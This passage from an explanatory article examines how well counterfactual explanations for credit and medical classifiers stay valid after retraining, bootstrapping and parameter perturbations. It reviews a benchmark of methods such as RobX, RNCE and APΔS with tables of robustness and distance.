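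The largest movement may also exaggerate how much a network changed. If one weight moved by 1.28 and all the others by 0.01, the largest movement would be the same as if every weight had moved by 1.28. A large movement harms a counterfactual only if it lowers the counterfactual's score.

The evidence is thin because all 50 counterfactuals for each dataset were tested on the same replacement network. If a quarter of all possible replacements would reject at least one of the 50, there would still be a 0.75⁴, or about 32%, chance that four independent replacements all accept every counterfactual.

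Jiang and colleagues used more replacements in their 2024 article, testing each counterfactual on 15 networks retrained in three ways. Across four datasets, the closest counterfactuals stayed valid 22% to 63% of the time. Adding the interval test at the tuned radius raised this to between 99.8% and 100%, but the counterfactuals were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far from the original inputs. The test's margin therefore helps under real retraining, even where the proof doesn't apply. But Jiang and colleagues had tuned the radius on similar retrained networks, which partly explains the high figures.

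### One set of counterfactuals, eight kinds of change

These experiments cannot show how the methods compare, because researchers usually tested each method on changed models they had chosen themselves. *RobustX* introduced an open-source library that gives many methods a common interface, and described a lack of standard benchmarks. In September 2026, Kostrzewa and Zięba published a benchmark that makes the comparison possible.

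The experiments used four datasets with numeric features: breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC. Five base networks were trained on each dataset from different starting weights, each with two hidden layers of 32 nodes. Every method then produced one counterfactual for each selected test case that the base network had rejected, or 3,093 requests per method.

For each base network, Kostrzewa and Zięba also built 200 changed models, 25 in each of eight families. They used none of these models to generate counterfactuals or tune the methods. The next table shows how much each family changed predictions on the test data, averaged over the datasets.

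| Family | What changes | Decisions changed | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Training cases resampled with replacement | 4.92% | 0.039 |
| Architecture | Width and depth of the network | 4.69% | 0.038 |
| New seed | Starting weights | 4.57% | 0.036 |
| Label update | 1%, 5% or 10% of labels flipped | 3.69% | 0.045 |
| Training settings | Optimiser, learning rate, weight decay | 3.10% | 0.028 |
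| Added data | 25% to 100% of a reserved pool | 2.18% | 0.017 |
| Deleted data | 1%, 5% or 10% of cases removed | 1.87% | 0.014 |
| Bounded perturbation | Random parameter movements up to 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.007 |

The bounded perturbations are the only family that a parameter bound describes directly, and they changed the fewest decisions, about a fifth as many as a new seed did. The family mixes five radii from 0.001 to 0.05, and larger radii would probably have changed more decisions. The perturbations were also in random directions, whereas the strict certificate has to cover the worst direction.

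Average changes over the test data do not indicate how many counterfactuals will fail. Retraining with new seeds changed fewer than one decision in 20, but on breast cancer data it invalidated half the counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues. Those counterfactuals lie much closer to the decision boundary than most test cases do.

### Coverage, validity and distance

A method can look robust because it fails before the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore report three rates:

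- **Coverage** is the share of requests for which the method returns a counterfactual.
- **Base validity** is the share of returned counterfactuals that the base network accepts.
- **Empirical robustness** is the average share of changed models that accept a counterfactual, counting only those that the base network accepts.

Multiplying the three gives end-to-end robustness, the share of requests that lead to advice that works both before and after the change. On the wine data, ROAR returned a counterfactual for every request, but the base network accepted only 72.8% of them. Those stayed valid 93.1% of the time, which sounds robust, but the end-to-end figure is

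1 × 0.728 × 0.931 ≈ 67.8%.

A plain nearest-neighbour search, with no protection against model changes, reached 82.0%.

The next table gives end-to-end robustness over all eight families, with the distance in brackets. The distance is the average change per feature, divided by how much that feature typically varies in the training data. RobX appears twice because Kostrzewa and Zięba tested it with a moderate and a strict threshold.

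| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter (baseline) | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.0% (0.44) |
| Nearest neighbour (baseline) | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| ROAR | 94.6% (1.23) | 90.8% (1.31) | 67.8% (0.41) | 86.2% (0.48) |
| Robust Bayesian recourse | 77.1% (1.10) | 81.7% (0.54) | 75.7% (0.33) | 65.2% (0.49) |
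| APΔS | 53.1% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.5% (0.24) | 93.8% (0.36) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.7% (0.92) |
| RobX, moderate | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% (2.62) | 100.0% (2.32) | 100.0% (1.30) | 100.0% (1.37) |

Three methods did well in every family. Across all combinations of dataset and family, empirical robustness was at least 95% for RNCE, at least 99.4% for RobX and above 91% for BetaRCE. BetaRCE selected its counterfactuals using 32 bootstrap models that shared the base network's starting weights, so its results for new seeds and architectures show that it also protects against changes it had not sampled.

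The most robust method always required the largest changes to the input. On HELOC, the strict version of RobX produced counterfactuals 43% further from the applicants than the moderate version did, with no visible gain in robustness. But distance alone doesn't explain the differences in robustness. APΔS returned the closest counterfactuals on every dataset, yet it was far more robust than the method of Wachter and colleagues on the wine and HELOC data.

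### Why APΔS failed on one dataset and not another

On breast cancer data, the robustness of APΔS fell from 94% under bounded perturbations to 11% under new seeds, probably because its radius was only about 0.0076. The radius was this small because of how Kostrzewa and Zięba chose it.

They trained each base network for one extra pass through a sample of new data, repeated this ten times, and took the largest change in any parameter as the radius. The breast cancer sample had 57 records in batches of eight, so each pass took eight training steps. The training algorithm, Adam, usually changes a parameter by no more than about its learning rate at each step. The learning rate was 0.001, so the radius could hardly exceed 0.008. On the diabetes data, ten steps gave a radius of just under 0.01.

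For these two datasets, the radius mostly reflected the number of training steps. The larger wine and HELOC samples took 82 and 104 steps, and their radii were 0.034 to 0.050. APΔS was much more robust on wine and HELOC. We would expect this difference if the radius works as a safety margin, though four datasets can't prove that the radius caused it. A radius measured from a brief update doesn't measure how much a model changes when a lender retrains it from scratch.

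The small radius also helps explain why APΔS fell short of 100% under bounded perturbations. Three of the five perturbation radii (0.01, 0.02 and 0.05) were larger than the radius APΔS used on the breast cancer data.

Kostrzewa and Zięba also checked the finished APΔS counterfactuals on a fresh sample of bounded models. Between 78.0% and 98.9% of requests passed, depending on the dataset. A counterfactual can fail this check even if at least 99.5% of the bounded models accept it. If 99.98% accept it, about a quarter of fresh samples of 1,378 models will still contain at least one rejection.

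### Margin or training points?

RNCE's success is harder to interpret because its certificate covered parameter changes of up to 0.005, while networks trained from independent starting weights can differ by more than 100 times that amount. The nearest-neighbour baseline also returns training points but doesn't test them, so comparing the two methods shows roughly what the interval test adds.

| Dataset | Failures, nearest neighbour | Failures, RNCE | Extra distance |
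|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Diabetes | 14.1% | 2.1% | 11% |
| Wine | 18.0% | 1.1% | 19% |
| HELOC | 16.9% | 0.8% | 10% |

The test removed most of the remaining failures with a modest increase in distance. Using training points probably helps too, but the benchmark doesn't isolate that effect. Wachter and colleagues' method failed much more often than the nearest-neighbour search, but its counterfactuals also lay closer to the original inputs and probably had less margin.

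A radius of 0.005 can require a large margin because the test considers the case where every parameter moves against the applicant at once. The HELOC networks have 1,761 parameters. In a linear model with that many equally influential parameters, a counterfactual that passes at 0.005 has a margin of about seven standard deviations against independent random movements of up to 0.05. Parameters in a real network differ in influence, so the true margin is probably smaller. This helps explain why counterfactuals survive random perturbations, but retraining moves parameters together, so the effect of retraining has to be measured.

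A counterfactual does not have to be a training point, or even realistic, to survive retraining. In the experiment by Marzari and colleagues, an outlier detector classed about three quarters of the certified diabetes counterfactuals as anomalous, but all of them remained valid under the single replacement network.

### Does RobX's success support the other definition?

Hamman and colleagues based their stability measure partly on RobX. The benchmark results for RobX show that a local test of the base model's scores can select advice that remains valid after retraining, but they don't show that retraining meets the three conditions for a naturally occurring change.

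RobX and RNCE also give similar advice. Both rely on training points with some margin. On HELOC, the moderate version of RobX moved applicants a distance of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for RNCE, and the two methods' robustness differed by less than one percentage point. Two incompatible definitions of a small change can therefore lead to methods that perform almost equally well, so a good score for either method is weak evidence for the definition behind it.

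T-Rex, the method that Hamman and colleagues designed for their definition, was not part of the benchmark. The closest comparison is in the 2024 article by Jiang and colleagues, which includes ST-CE, a method that uses a stability score to choose training points, much as T-Rex:NN does. ST-CE's counterfactuals stayed valid for 98.7% to 100% of the retrained networks, about the same as RNCE's, but only 20% to 92% of them passed the interval test at the tuned radius. On HELOC, 60% failed the test, yet every one stayed valid for all 15 retrained networks. A lender that discarded every counterfactual that failed the test would therefore have discarded many that stayed valid.

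The benchmark also does not show whether retraining preserves expected predictions, because its score differences are absolute values, which do not distinguish a rise from a fall. To test this, researchers would have to average the changed models' scores at each counterfactual and compare that average with the base model's score. The 25 reseeded networks for each base network would allow a rough check. If their scores at a point have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average has a standard error of only 0.01.

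The published figures imply a minimum for the variance limit ν. By the inequality that links variance to score differences, an average difference of 0.036 requires ν to be at least 0.036², or about 0.0013. If ν equals that minimum and the expectation condition holds, at most 1.4% of reseeded models would reject a realistic counterfactual that scores 0.8. But ν must limit the variance at every realistic input, and some scores surely vary much more than the average.

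The definition of naturally occurring change fits retraining from scratch better in one respect, because it allows the parameters to move as far as they actually do in retraining. A parameter bound fits brief updates better, since the lender can measure how far the parameters move and get a guarantee for every model within that distance.

### Harder retraining gives lower scores

The near-perfect results for RobX depend on how Kostrzewa and Zięba retrained their models and set RobX's threshold. The same two researchers, with Jerzy Stefanowski, reported much lower figures in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. The hardest test in that paper used 30 replacement models trained on resampled records from a part of the dataset that the base model had never seen. The benchmark trained its bootstrap models on resampled records from the base model's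 own training data.

The table shows the share of these replacements that accepted each method's counterfactuals.

| Base model and dataset | RobX, lowest threshold | RobX, highest threshold | BetaRCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, diabetes | 77.0% | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| Neural network, HELOC | 78.6% | 96.8% | 79.2% |
| Logistic regression, diabetes | 41.3% | 73.8% | 79.7% |
| Logistic regression, HELOC | 43.3% | 99.6% | 90.3% |

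The "lowest threshold" is the lowest value that gave a valid counterfactual for every case in a validation sample, and the "highest" is the largest such value. Raising the threshold for the neural network on HELOC improved robustness by 18 percentage points but made the required change to the input 2.4 times as large. The diabetes figure of 77.0% is low partly because about 13% of those counterfactuals were already invalid on the base network.

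The paper attributes RobX's weaker results to poor calibration, meaning that the base model's scores don't match how often cases belong to the desired class. RobX relies entirely on those scores, so if the base model is overconfident in some region, every point there can look stable, and sampling more points around the counterfactual won't reveal the overconfidence.

The logistic regression results are also relevant to the expectation condition. The base models accepted all of RobX's counterfactuals, but at the lowest threshold only 41% to 43% of the replacement models did. Either the scores fell on average, which breaks the condition, or they scattered unevenly around the old scores. The same two explanations apply to the closest counterfactuals in the tests by Hamman and colleagues.

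### Changes and models outside the benchmark

Most of the benchmark's families change one thing at a time. All except the new-seed family reuse the base network's random seed, so a lender that retrains on new records with a new seed combines two changes that the benchmark tests only separately. The added records also come from the same dataset as the old ones, so the benchmark doesn't test the kind of shift in the data that a recession might cause.

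The networks are also small, with 1,377 to 2,081 parameters. Kostrzewa and Zięba chose one neural architecture for all the base models because RNCE and APΔS need neural networks, and they tested only numeric tables with two classes. Larger networks could change the comparison in either direction. A worst-case parameter test may become stricter as the number of parameters grows, because more of them can change to the applicant's disadvantage. Exact solvers also become slower. RobX would still run because it needs only the model's scores, but its results on these small networks do not show whether a larger model's scores around a counterfactual would predict what happens after retraining.
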